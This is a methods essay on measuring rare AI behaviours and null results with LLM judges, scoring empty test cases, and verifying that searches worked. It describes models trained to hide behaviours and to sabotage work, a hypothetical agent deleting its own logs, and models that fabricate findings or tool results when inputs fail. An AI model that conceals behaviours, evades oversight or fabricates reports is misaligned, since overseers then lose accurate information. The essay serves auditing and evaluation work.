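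Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest usually leave their published figures uncorrected. They apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias comes close to the smallest change they need to detect. In the researcher's search, the false-positive rate equals the measured rate, which is far above the one-tenth threshold. The Pinterest team also treats any sudden rise as suspect, since false positives inflate measurements of rare content. They have the model label the same items again, and they send the most influential positives to experts.

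*ScopeBench* reports two main results. The first is a lower limit on the agents' violations, which counts only those verified by a program and so doesn't depend on the judge. The second is an estimate that adds the judge's uncorrected flags. A third figure, corrected for the judge's error rates, serves only as a check because those rates come from a pilot audit. This suits a search for a rare target, because the reader can see how much of the result depends on the judge.

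The correction doesn't work for a detector that never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the ordering agent's gate, which reported no failures even where human reviewers found defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Estimating the most defects such a detector could have missed takes a different method. Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which misses are the main problem, the opposite of the researcher's case. If a gate with a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false positives reports defects in 10% of cases, the true figure is 50%. They offer this only as an order of magnitude because they measured sensitivity by type of defect, not for each turn of a conversation.

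A more common mistake is to measure a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and use them for another's. Suppose a second agent also never deletes its logs but does more routine cleanup, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.95 and it flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts. Correcting with the specificity measured on the first agent gives 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%, so the second agent appears to delete logs in 38 of the 1,000 transcripts.

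*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests how much error such sharing can cause. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds of item equally often, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates in proportion to 1/J. In simulations that compared two models, with a J of 0.3 for the first, the shared correction became less accurate than the raw judgments once J for the second reached 0.6.

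The paper also used real answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. A shared correction in this subject ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. On maths questions, the judge's values were closer together, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the corrections worked relatively well. Lee and colleagues are right that the correction tolerates a change in how common the target is, but only if the judge's errors depend only on whether the target is present.

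Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that avoids dividing by J. People label a random sample of the researcher's own transcripts, and she subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the apparent rate. If the judge flags two of 100 sampled transcripts and people find no deletion in any of the 100, the average error is 2% and the estimate is 2% - 2% = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. With no log deletion and 100 labelled transcripts, the paper's formulas give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for Rogan-Gladen. The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the transcripts being studied, so controls from an earlier project can't be used.

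### Borrowing a floor from an earlier period

Sometimes older data can serve as the known-empty controls. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how many references in scientific papers cite works invented by a language model. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dating from 2020 onwards, against two large databases of publications. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped to correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% of references unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar reduced the number further.

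Many of the references that remained unmatched were real but had formatting errors or cited works missing from the databases. Counting them all as inventions would have produced a steady rate of invented references even in 2020, before authors had tools such as ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues used the fairly stable unmatched rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
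|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science papers) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025.

The excess of 0.21% is credible, even though a null result can be misreported as a similarly small rate. The same pipeline produced both the floor and the later figures, and other evidence supports the finding. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

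The method assumes that the floor would have stayed flat without language models. If the databases take longer to list recent publications, for example, the unmatched rate would rise even if no more references were invented, and the estimate would be too high. The pipeline also accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title. Invented works are beginning to appear there because papers cite them, so the pipeline counts some of them as real, which makes the estimate too low.

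Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, the excess can't show which references are invented. If the floor were 0.5% and the current rate 0.9%, an unmatched reference would have a 44% chance (0.4/0.9) of being invented. Zhao and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to study who cites the invented works, instead of labelling each reference as real or false.

If the researcher had transcripts from before the agent gained permission to delete logs, she could estimate a floor from them in the same way. Those transcripts would be good controls only if the agent had been doing similar work, including routine cleanup.

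### Half the detection limit

Environmental chemists have long faced a version of this problem. A laboratory that tests water for a pollutant can't measure concentrations below its detection limit, so it reports them as non-detects, such as "less than 2 micrograms per litre". To calculate an average, many analysts replaced each non-detect with half the limit, in this case 1 microgram per litre. The statistician Dennis Helsel has long criticised the practice because it inserts numbers that nobody measured.

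The invented numbers depend on the instrument, not the water. If ten samples are all non-detects at a limit of 2, their average becomes 1. If a better instrument with a limit of 0.5 also detects nothing, the average falls to 0.25. The river appears to be 75% cleaner, although neither set of tests found any pollutant. Helsel recommends using statistical methods that treat each non-detect as a value somewhere below the limit, and reporting the share of samples above the limit.

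The example detector in Inspect Scout makes a similar substitution when it converts "unsure" to 0.5. If it were unsure about 40 of 1,000 transcripts and found nothing in the rest, the average would be 0.02, the same as for 20 definite findings. The comparison with chemistry is imperfect, because a little of the pollutant may still be present after a non-detect, whereas a judge's score of 1 is supposed to mean that the behaviour is absent.

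### Reporting the share and the severity separately

The chemists' advice suggests replacing the overall average with two figures. The first is the share of transcripts in which the judge found any log deletion, and the second is the average severity among those transcripts alone. Here are the researcher's scores next to an invented second set with the same mean:

| | Researcher's scores | Second set |
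|---|---|---|
| Scores | 950 ones, 40 twos, 10 threes | 993 ones, 1 seven, 6 tens |
| Mean of all transcripts | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Share above 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| Mean of those above 1 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

The first set could easily come from a judge that raises scores without clear evidence, while the second contains seven transcripts that someone should read today. Reporting the figures separately loses no information, since a reader can calculate the overall mean as 1 + 0.05 × (2.2 - 1).

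Real results can differ just as much from their averages. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education used either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, to plan a dangerous biology project. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero for their plans, and so did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that gap comes from one person in the Kimi K3 group who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If share and severity are reported separately, the shares above zero are 10% for Beam and 20% for Kimi K3, and the severity figures are based on one person and two people, respectively. Reflection AI gave these details and concluded that neither model offered novices material help.

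In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that people and AI models had made of research papers. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had first judged it correct, so incorrect criticisms had no significance rating instead of a low one. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant. Averaging in the incorrect criticisms at the lowest significance score would have obscured this difference.

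Reporting the rate and severity separately doesn't correct a wrong finding, however. If the agent never deleted a log, "5% of transcripts, with a mean severity of 2.2" is still false, and it may sound worse than 1.06 out of 10. The advantage is that the researcher can read the 50 transcripts that make up the 5%.

The share also depends on where she sets the cut-off. Counting scores of 2 or more gives 5%, 3 or more gives 1%, and 4 or more gives none. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in language models, repeats its analysis with 15 combinations of cut-offs to check whether the models stay in the same order. A stable order isn't enough for a null result, because every model could still have a false rate that rises and falls with the cut-off. The researcher should choose her cut-off before she sees the scores, and report the number of transcripts at each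 score so that readers can try other cut-offs.

The average severity can mislead too, because the group of transcripts it covers can change. If a better prompt stopped the judge from giving the 40 mistaken twos, the share would fall from 5% to 1%, but the average severity of the rest would rise from 2.2 to 3. Someone following only the second figure would think the agent's behaviour had become worse. The number of transcripts included in the average should always appear beside it.

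After reading the 50 transcripts, the researcher can report that the judge scored 50 of 1,000 above 1 and that none of those 50 contained log deletion. The confirmed share is 0 out of 50. Severity has no value because there are no confirmed cases to average, so she should mark it "not applicable". If her program fills in the lowest score on the scale instead, the final table will again show a severity of 1 for behavior she did not find.

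## Scoring test cases whose correct answer is nothing

The researcher had to leave severity blank because there were no confirmed cases to average. The same problem arises when someone tests a search system on a case with nothing to find, and how they handle it can determine which system looks best.

### Why the usual scores are undefined

Suppose a test asks a system to list every log deletion in a transcript, then compares its list with a reference list made by a person. Precision is the share of the system's entries that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference entries that the system found. F1 combines the two:

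F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries in the system's list + entries in the reference list)

If only one of the two lists (correct answers and reported findings) is empty, F1 is 0, which is fair for either a miss or a false finding. If both are empty, precision, recall and F1 are all 0/0, which is undefined. Whoever writes the scoring program has to choose a convention, such as leaving the case out or counting it as 1 or 0.

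If a system returns an empty list for a test case whose correct answer is nothing, scoring the case as 1 treats the empty list as a correct answer. Leaving the case out makes sense if the score is meant to measure only how well a system finds things that exist. There is little reason to score it as 0, but a programmer might do so just to stop the program from crashing.

Here is how the choice affects two systems tested on 100 documents, of which 60 contain no target and 40 contain one each. System A returns nothing for the 60 documents without a target. It finds the target in 30 of the other 40 and returns nothing for the remaining ten. System B returns one item for every document and finds the target in 36 of the 40 that contain one. Each score is the average F1 over the documents.

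| Treatment of empty documents | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30/40 = 0.75 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| Count a correct empty list as 1 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 36/100 = 0.36 |
| Count a correct empty list as 0 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 36/100 = 0.36 |

System B reports a false finding in every empty document, yet it ranks first under two of the three conventions. Counting 0/0 as 0 is the hardest convention to defend, because correctly reporting nothing then scores the same as inventing a finding.

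"Leaving out the empty cases" can also mean either dropping every empty document or dropping only the undefined scores. The table drops all 60 empty documents for both systems. A program that drops only undefined scores would remove those 60 documents for A but none for B, because B's false findings there give it a defined score of 0. A would then average 0.75 and B 0.36, but over different sets of documents.

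Pooling the entries from all documents before calculating F1 avoids most of the difficulty. System A has 30 correct entries out of 30 listed, and the reference has 40, so its F1 is 60/70, or 0.86. System B has 36 correct out of 100 listed, so its F1 is 72/140, or 0.51. False findings in empty documents now count against B. But a document with many targets influences a pooled score more than a document with one. And the score is still undefined if no document in the test set contains a target and the system returns nothing.

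### Empty lists counted as disagreement

Treating empty lists as zeros distorted several results in a published study. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work. The study showed 479 photographs to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Seven prompts asked for objects and their uses from different points of view, such as a chef's or a wheelchair user's. The study measured the overlap between two reports on the same photograph by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words in the two together. In the earlier version, Farzulla concluded from the low overlap that over 90% of a model's description depended on the point of view.

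One of the models, from the Qwen family, returned an empty list in 363 of 3,213 readable reports. The earlier paper stated that it excluded empty lists, but the code kept them and gave every pair that included one an overlap score of 0, even when both lists were empty and so agreed completely. The error affected 2,037 of 9,244 comparisons, or 22%. Excluding those comparisons raised the average overlap from 0.094 to 0.121.

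That change is small in absolute terms, and the remaining reports still differ a great deal. But it matters for the comparison with a second model, which returned no empty lists and had an average overlap of 0.160. Removing the empty lists reduced the gap between the models from 0.066 to 0.039, so about 40% of the apparent difference came from how empty lists were scored.

The error also seems to have produced a false pattern. The chef prompt accounted for 307 of the 363 empty lists. A statistical analysis of the reports had found a factor almost exclusive to the chef, and the earlier paper named this factor the "Culinary Manifold". About two thirds of the chef's data in that analysis was the same blank text. When Farzulla treated the blanks as missing, the chef's weight on the factor dropped from 0.95 to 0.32, and the revised paper withdraws the interpretation.

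Leaving out the empty lists may also bias the sample. Only 115 of the 479 photographs had a non-empty report from all seven points of view, and photographs in which a chef finds something to list may not be typical of the rest. Farzulla therefore recommends reporting how often a model gave a usable answer separately from how similar the answers were. The records also don't show whether an empty list meant that the photograph contained nothing for a chef to list or that the model had failed to answer, so it is unknown how many of the 363 were correct null results.

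### Silent days

Some test designers include empty cases on purpose. In 2015, TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, ran a test of phone notifications. Systems monitored a live sample of Twitter for ten days and could send up to ten tweets a day for each "interest profile", a description of what a user wanted to hear about. Lin, Efron and colleagues (2015) report in *Overview of the TREC-2015 Microblog Track* that four of the 51 scored profiles had no relevant tweets. The organisers kept these four to test whether systems could recognise that there was nothing to send.

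One of the test profiles asked about terrorist activity on Bastille Day, when there was none. The organisers could not distinguish this profile from the others by how many tweets the systems returned or how much the systems agreed with one another. The number of tweets a system returned therefore did not show whether there was anything to find.

Even profiles with relevant tweets had days without any, which the organisers later called "silent days". On a silent day, a system scored 1 if it sent nothing and 0 if it sent anything. On other days, its score was the average value of the tweets it sent. A highly relevant tweet was worth 1, a relevant one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0, with deductions for delay and repetition.

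A system that never sent anything would have scored 0.2471 under these rules. There were 510 daily scores (51 profiles over ten days), so 126 of them must have been for silent days. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* that most of the systems entered did not beat this score. The rules may be partly responsible, because staying silent on a silent day earned twice as much as promptly sending a relevant tweet on another day. A system that sent something every day needed to average about 0.33 on the other 384 daily scores to match one that sent nothing.

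Tan and colleagues compared this rule with one that gives every system 0 on a silent day, whatever it does. In favour of crediting silence, they argue that a user with many profiles doesn't want a stream of pointless notifications. But a user can't tell whether a silence was correct, so she has no reason to reward it. An all-or-nothing score also makes a system harder to tune, because one extra tweet can take a day's score from 1 to 0.

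Tan and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the 2015 systems' scores under the two rules, so the treatment of silent days largely determined which systems looked good. Without studies of real users, they couldn't tell which rule better matched what people want. The case for crediting silence is stronger for a search whose report someone will act on. The objection that users can't recognise a correct silence applies to a phone that doesn't buzz, but a search can report that it looked and found nothing.

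The following year's organisers published scores under both rules and kept credit for silence in the main one. Lin, Roegiest and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track*, also describe a measure called "gain minus pain":

α × (total value of relevant items) - (1 - α) × (number of irrelevant items)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a useful item matters compared with a false one. Nothing is divided, so 0/0 can't occur. Here are the results for Systems A and B if each correct item has a value of 1:

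| α | System A | System B | A system that returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 9.9 | -31.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 15.0 | -14.0 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

This measure gives no credit for reporting nothing, but it scores a false finding lower than reporting nothing, much as a penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worse than abstaining. It also shows whether a system is more useful than no system. Someone still has to choose α, and the organisers reported results for all three values instead of settling on one.

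A system that did nothing would have scored 0.2339 on the main measure in 2016. The organisers called this "surprisingly competitive" and added that earlier TREC filtering tests had shown the same thing.

The label "silent" may also be wrong. The assessors read only tweets that at least one system had returned, so a day could be marked silent because every system missed a relevant tweet. People also disagreed about what was relevant. In 2016, NIST's assessors found no relevant tweets for one of the 56 profiles that NIST scored, although paid assessors who judged tweets on their phones had marked at least one as relevant for each of the 56.

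Later reading tests also included empty cases. SQuAD 2.0 and the benchmark by Riley and colleagues contain questions that their passages don't answer, and Barali and Paudel included documents with nothing to list. But some tests still omit empty cases, including tests of systems whose false findings could do harm.

### What a test without empty cases misses

A test in which every case contains the target can't measure how often a system reports something in a clean case. ErrorBench has this limitation because all of its passages contain errors. Tuning a system on such a test will also push it towards always reporting something, since an empty answer is never correct.

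*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviours in language models, has the same gap. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent questions a model and submits up to ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another model judges that any guess matches the planted behaviour.

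None of the 56 audit targets is an unmodified model. The researchers tested the original Llama 3.3 70B, from which they made the targets, only as a baseline for measuring how strongly the trained models showed their behaviours and what side effects the training had.

The instructions also rule out a null result. They tell the investigator that someone has planted a behaviour, and to keep looking even if it is certain it has found that behaviour. There is no penalty for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The best tool's success rate of 58.0%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary conversation, therefore measures sensitivity under favourable conditions. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare tools. But someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether it is hiding anything, and AuditBench can't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that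 has none.

Some of the paper's results suggest that false leads are common. One tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool. The researchers also had a language model check 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. It flagged several kinds, but only one was reproducible, and that one came from a bug in the training data. The others appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 repeat attempts.

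The obvious way to measure false alarms would be to run the investigator on the original Llama. Its instructions would have to change first, because an agent told that there is a hidden behaviour will probably name one. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the original model's existing quirks, so a report that it flatters people might be true. A partial check that takes less work would be to compare the guesses about each trained model with the 13 behaviours that nobody planted in it, to see how often ten guesses match one by chance.

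### What clean controls add

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with hidden behaviours and five matching controls without them. They tried ten known methods of getting a model to reveal such a behaviour, collected 100 responses per model with each method, and had a judge look for the behaviour. The judge found it in the controls at about the same rate as in the models that were hiding it. Without the controls, those findings would have looked like successful detections.

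They propose instead training a small part of a model on examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it with less training. They compared seven AuditBench models with the unmodified Qwen3-14B those models were made from, and the difference was clearest when they trained 10% to 20% of the adjustable parameters. When they trained too many, the unmodified model learned the behaviour too and the difference disappeared.

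Unlike AuditBench, this study includes a comparison with an unmodified model, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Kane and colleagues selected the seven models because the models showed their behaviours clearly, and compared all of them with one clean model. They did not test how often an auditor using the method would report such a behaviour in an unfamiliar clean model.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit at Anthropic that included benign models from the start. The auditor, a person working with an automated agent, examined five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign, and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. This is encouraging, but with only two benign models, an auditor who wrongly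 accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

The benign models were useful partly because they misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, a benign model gave a false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released model, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. Clean cases that are too easy can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

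### How many empty cases to include

A test set can also have too many empty cases. If a correct empty list counts as 1, a system that always answers "none" gets a score equal to the share of empty cases. The table adds such a system to the earlier example and varies that share, assuming each system's performance on each kind of document stays constant.

| Share of empty documents | System A | System B | Always "none" |
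|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.99 |

System B ranks first when fewer than about 13% of the documents are empty, so adding just a few empty cases may not expose that it always reports something. When 99% are empty, System A scores barely higher than a system that never reports anything. If there has to be a single score, an even split between empty and non-empty documents is a sensible default, because a system that always reports something, or one that never does, can then score at most 0.50.

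It is better to report two scores. System A gets 1.00 on empty documents and 0.75 on the rest, System B gets 0 and 0.90, and the system that always answers "none" gets 1.00 and 0. These figures don't depend on the mix. Anyone who knows roughly how common the target is in their own material can then combine them:

expected score = share empty × score on empty cases + share not empty × score on the others

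With separate scores, the test set doesn't have to contain deletions in the same proportion as the material that the system will search. If the researcher expects log deletion in 1% of transcripts, she can weight the score for transcripts with deletions at 1% and the score for those without at 99% after the test. If she instead built a test set of 100 transcripts in those proportions, it would contain a single deletion, and her judge's score for finding deletions would depend on that one transcript.

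## Checking that an empty result came from a working search

A judge can do well on a test set and still return an empty result from the researcher's own transcripts because some other part of the search failed. For example, a file may not have loaded, or the search may have stopped after the first hundred transcripts. She can check for such failures with five questions:

1. Did the input reach the detector?
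2. Did the query run?
3. Did its terms match the words used in the material?
4. How much of the material did the search cover?
5. Would the detector have caught a real case?

She should ask these questions in this order, because a failure at one step makes the later answers meaningless. For example, if the transcripts never reached the judge, it doesn't matter how good the judge is.

### Did the input arrive?

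Language models often answer questions about material they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about images in 20 categories without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. A failed upload can have the same effect, and the answer gives no sign of it. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it answered "normal", but "normal" was still among its top answers. A missing input can therefore produce a false null result as well as a false finding.

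Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, sent three models 11,700 requests to diagnose a patient from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole, again with no image attached. The models gave a diagnosis 18% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's news article about the work (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). That average describes none of the models. The paper's results by model and type of patient imply that GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in about half of its responses, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 1%.

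When a request from a 65-year-old white man mentioned a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole", it declined all 100 times. So a model that declines in one test because an input is missing may still answer when the request is worded differently.

Each prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, which made the test harder than if a user had forgotten to attach an image. But an automated pipeline could easily produce the same error by filling in a standard prompt and then failing to load the file.

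Asking the model whether it received the input is an unreliable check. Vohra's output format had a field for whether an image was present and allowed a null diagnosis. In all 100 responses about the 65-year-old man's mole, Claude recorded that an image was present. Yet in 62 of the 94 responses with a diagnosis, its written explanation acknowledged that the image was missing.

The researcher's program should itself check that the judge received each transcript. It could add a different random code to the end of each one and ask the judge to copy it. A judge that can't return the code probably didn't receive the end of the transcript, though returning it doesn't show that the judge read the middle carefully. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the input, since answers that stay the same can't depend on it. This comparison works less well for a rare target,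 because a working judge will answer "no" to nearly every real transcript and may also answer "no" to every blank one.

### Did the query run?

Many searches depend on a tool that the model calls, such as a database. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, such as what a bank account's balance was, and made every tool call fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an invented or unusable value as real, or gave a false reason for not answering.

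With a typical business prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but returned no usable data, 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the text "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, and 8.1% were if the result was empty. There were 86 questions for each type of failure, so 8.1% is about seven answers.

Requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. This instruction needs adapting for a real search, where an empty result may be correct. The benchmark counted every empty result as a failure, and a model with only these two options might label a correct one "FAILED". It is safer for the program to record the tool's own status, with separate codes for an empty result and an error.

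A search tool can also hide a null result, because many tools return the closest passages they have even if none of them answers the query. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested seven agents on 557 questions after removing the passages that answered them from the search index. Three of the agents (two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 24% of the time on average with the ordinary tool, and 84% of the time when the tool instead reported that it had found no reliable results. The rate hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, because they answered from memory.

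In that test, the tool was told in advance which questions had no answer in the index. A real tool has to detect this itself, and the simplest detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried reported a failure on only 16% of such questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. Placing a low-confidence warning above the irrelevant passages made little difference.

A long list of queries isn't evidence of a thorough search either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that had stopped returning useful results. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Someone who saw only the query count might think the agent had searched carefully, when it had kept querying a broken tool.

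### Did the search terms match the material?

A query can run correctly and still find nothing because it uses the wrong words. Li and colleagues, who found the people-search service that returned nothing for "vice_president", also tested what language models do with such results by having them search live commercial services to answer questions such as how many people work in engineering at US companies. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with a response containing no records, although the true answers were in the millions.

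In 11 of the 94 runs, the model tried again before answering, but none of these attempts recovered the missing records. For information security staff, the models tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". These synonyms failed because the service listed such staff under a broader category, "it", which a model could learn only from the service's list of accepted terms. The field's description gave just one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. One model removed the filter, received 42.6 million records and then tried another term that didn't work.

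Another language model classified the final answers. In 41% of the empty runs, the answer wrongly stated that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without a hedge. In 12%, the answer included an invented figure. One model produced eight of these figures, including an estimate that about 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.

Most answers hedged their report of zero results, typically by adding that the database might be incomplete or the filter might need a different value. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't fix the problem, because it leaves the user to resolve the uncertainty with less information than the agent has. The user may not know which term the agent searched for, and the agent could have tested the filter before answering.

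The researchers chose tasks whose obvious search term the service didn't accept, so the fact that half of all runs ended with no records doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. They repeated the test on two other services and got no false empty results. But on one of them, all 23 searches for certified pre-owned cars used the filter "used", so the models received plausible results for the wrong question. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company through which they accessed all the services.

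The best remedy was to list every accepted term in the tool's machine-readable description, which cut failures for the department field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Someone who can't change the tool can rerun the query without the filter, as Li and colleagues recommend. Getting millions of records back would show that the database isn't empty, but the filtered result of zero could still be correct. A stronger test is to use the same filter with a term that must match something.

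The researcher can test her keyword search by looking for file deletions, which should be common because her agents often clear temporary folders. If she searches for "delete" and gets nothing, the agents probably used "rm", a command that removes files on many systems. She can read a few transcripts with routine cleanup, collect the commands they use, and search for those commands applied to logs. If she had searched only for "deleted the logs", the routine cleanup would not have appeared, and she would have had no sign that the search was missing commands.

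### How much did the search cover?

A service may return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and an agent may then describe them as if they were the full set. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such problems in 15 biology resources that AI agents use. They checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 in which a tool call appeared to succeed but the information was incomplete or misleading. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases. The agent generally reported obvious errors, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might have been cut short. They chose resources with documented weak points, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in general.

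A detector may also be unable to check some of the items it receives. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tests ways to find errors in materials data collected from scientific papers. One method compares the values that different papers report for the same material, and it needs at least three reports. Just over half of the materials in the test data had only one report, so the absence of a warning for those materials means that the method couldn't check them.

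To show what a null result covers, the researcher should record how many items remain after each step and account for any that drop out. Suppose the system that runs the agent lists 1,040 runs, but 40 of them left no transcript. Her null result covers only the other 1,000. The missing runs could also be the ones most likely to contain the behaviour, since an agent that deletes its own logs might have deleted its transcript too. She should find out why the transcripts are missing before she treats them as an ordinary 4% gap.

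She also needs to record how much of each transcript the judge read. If the judge can read only the first 100 steps of a 300-step run, a simple total of transcripts searched will include that run even though two thirds of it went unread.

### Would the detector have caught a real case?

If people have already found real cases by reading, the most direct test is to count how many the detector catches. Zhang and colleagues did this with the food-and-drink ordering agent. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated checks caught two (22%). The paper's running estimate across batches is about 18%, the "one in five" in its title.

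In another batch, the gate caught nothing, largely because it ignored the judge's scores. The judge was also worse at catching defects that required comparing several turns than those visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. In one conversation, a customer asked to see the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To catch the danger, the judge had to connect the allergy to the dairy products in the cart.

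The researcher's judge could have the same weakness. An agent might move its logs to a temporary folder at step 40 and clear the folder at step 90. Neither step looks like log deletion on its own, so a judge that reads the transcript in short pieces could miss the deletion.

The 22% is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine problems, and its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. Human reading is also an imperfect standard. When two people independently checked 80 of the conversations, one flagged 15 and the other nine, with only eight in common. The data also come from one agent for one coffee brand, and the test conversations included many of the situations that the gate handles worst.

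Because the researcher has no real deletions to test with, she can use planted positives, which are items that someone has deliberately added the target to. She copies some clean transcripts, inserts a log-deleting command and the output it would produce, and runs the copies through the whole search. The share that the judge flags estimates its sensitivity. If it flags none, she can't conclude anything from her empty result about whether the agent deletes logs. She needs to keep a list of the planted transcripts and remove them before counting the real results, so that she doesn't report them as real deletions.

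Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, used this method to test Gemini 3.0 Pro as a checker of academic papers. Each paper contained three planted errors: a misspelling, a word that reversed the meaning of a claim, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". Here are the results for 60 papers:

| Test | Papers | Planted errors found | Share | 95% interval |
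|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1% to 7% |

With samples this small, the first two rows can't show whether single documents or small batches work better. The drop in the third row is far too large to be chance.

In the large batches, the model never reported that it couldn't complete the task. It filled in the requested table with made-up errors, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", along with page numbers and supposed original text. None of these phrases appeared in the papers, so a program could have rejected them by searching each paper for the quoted phrase. But that would have left a nearly empty result from a search that had missed 140 of 144 errors. Without the planted errors to check against, that result would have suggested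 that the papers had few errors.

Batch size may not explain the collapse. Parekh and colleagues split the 48 papers into six batches of eight, but the model had found 15 of the 21 errors planted in a "small" batch of seven. One more paper is unlikely to make that much difference. They also gave the model web addresses instead of the papers' text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve some of them. If so, the model was describing papers it had never received, much as other models described missing images. They tested one model and ran each test once, so the study shows that such a collapse can happen, but not why or how often.

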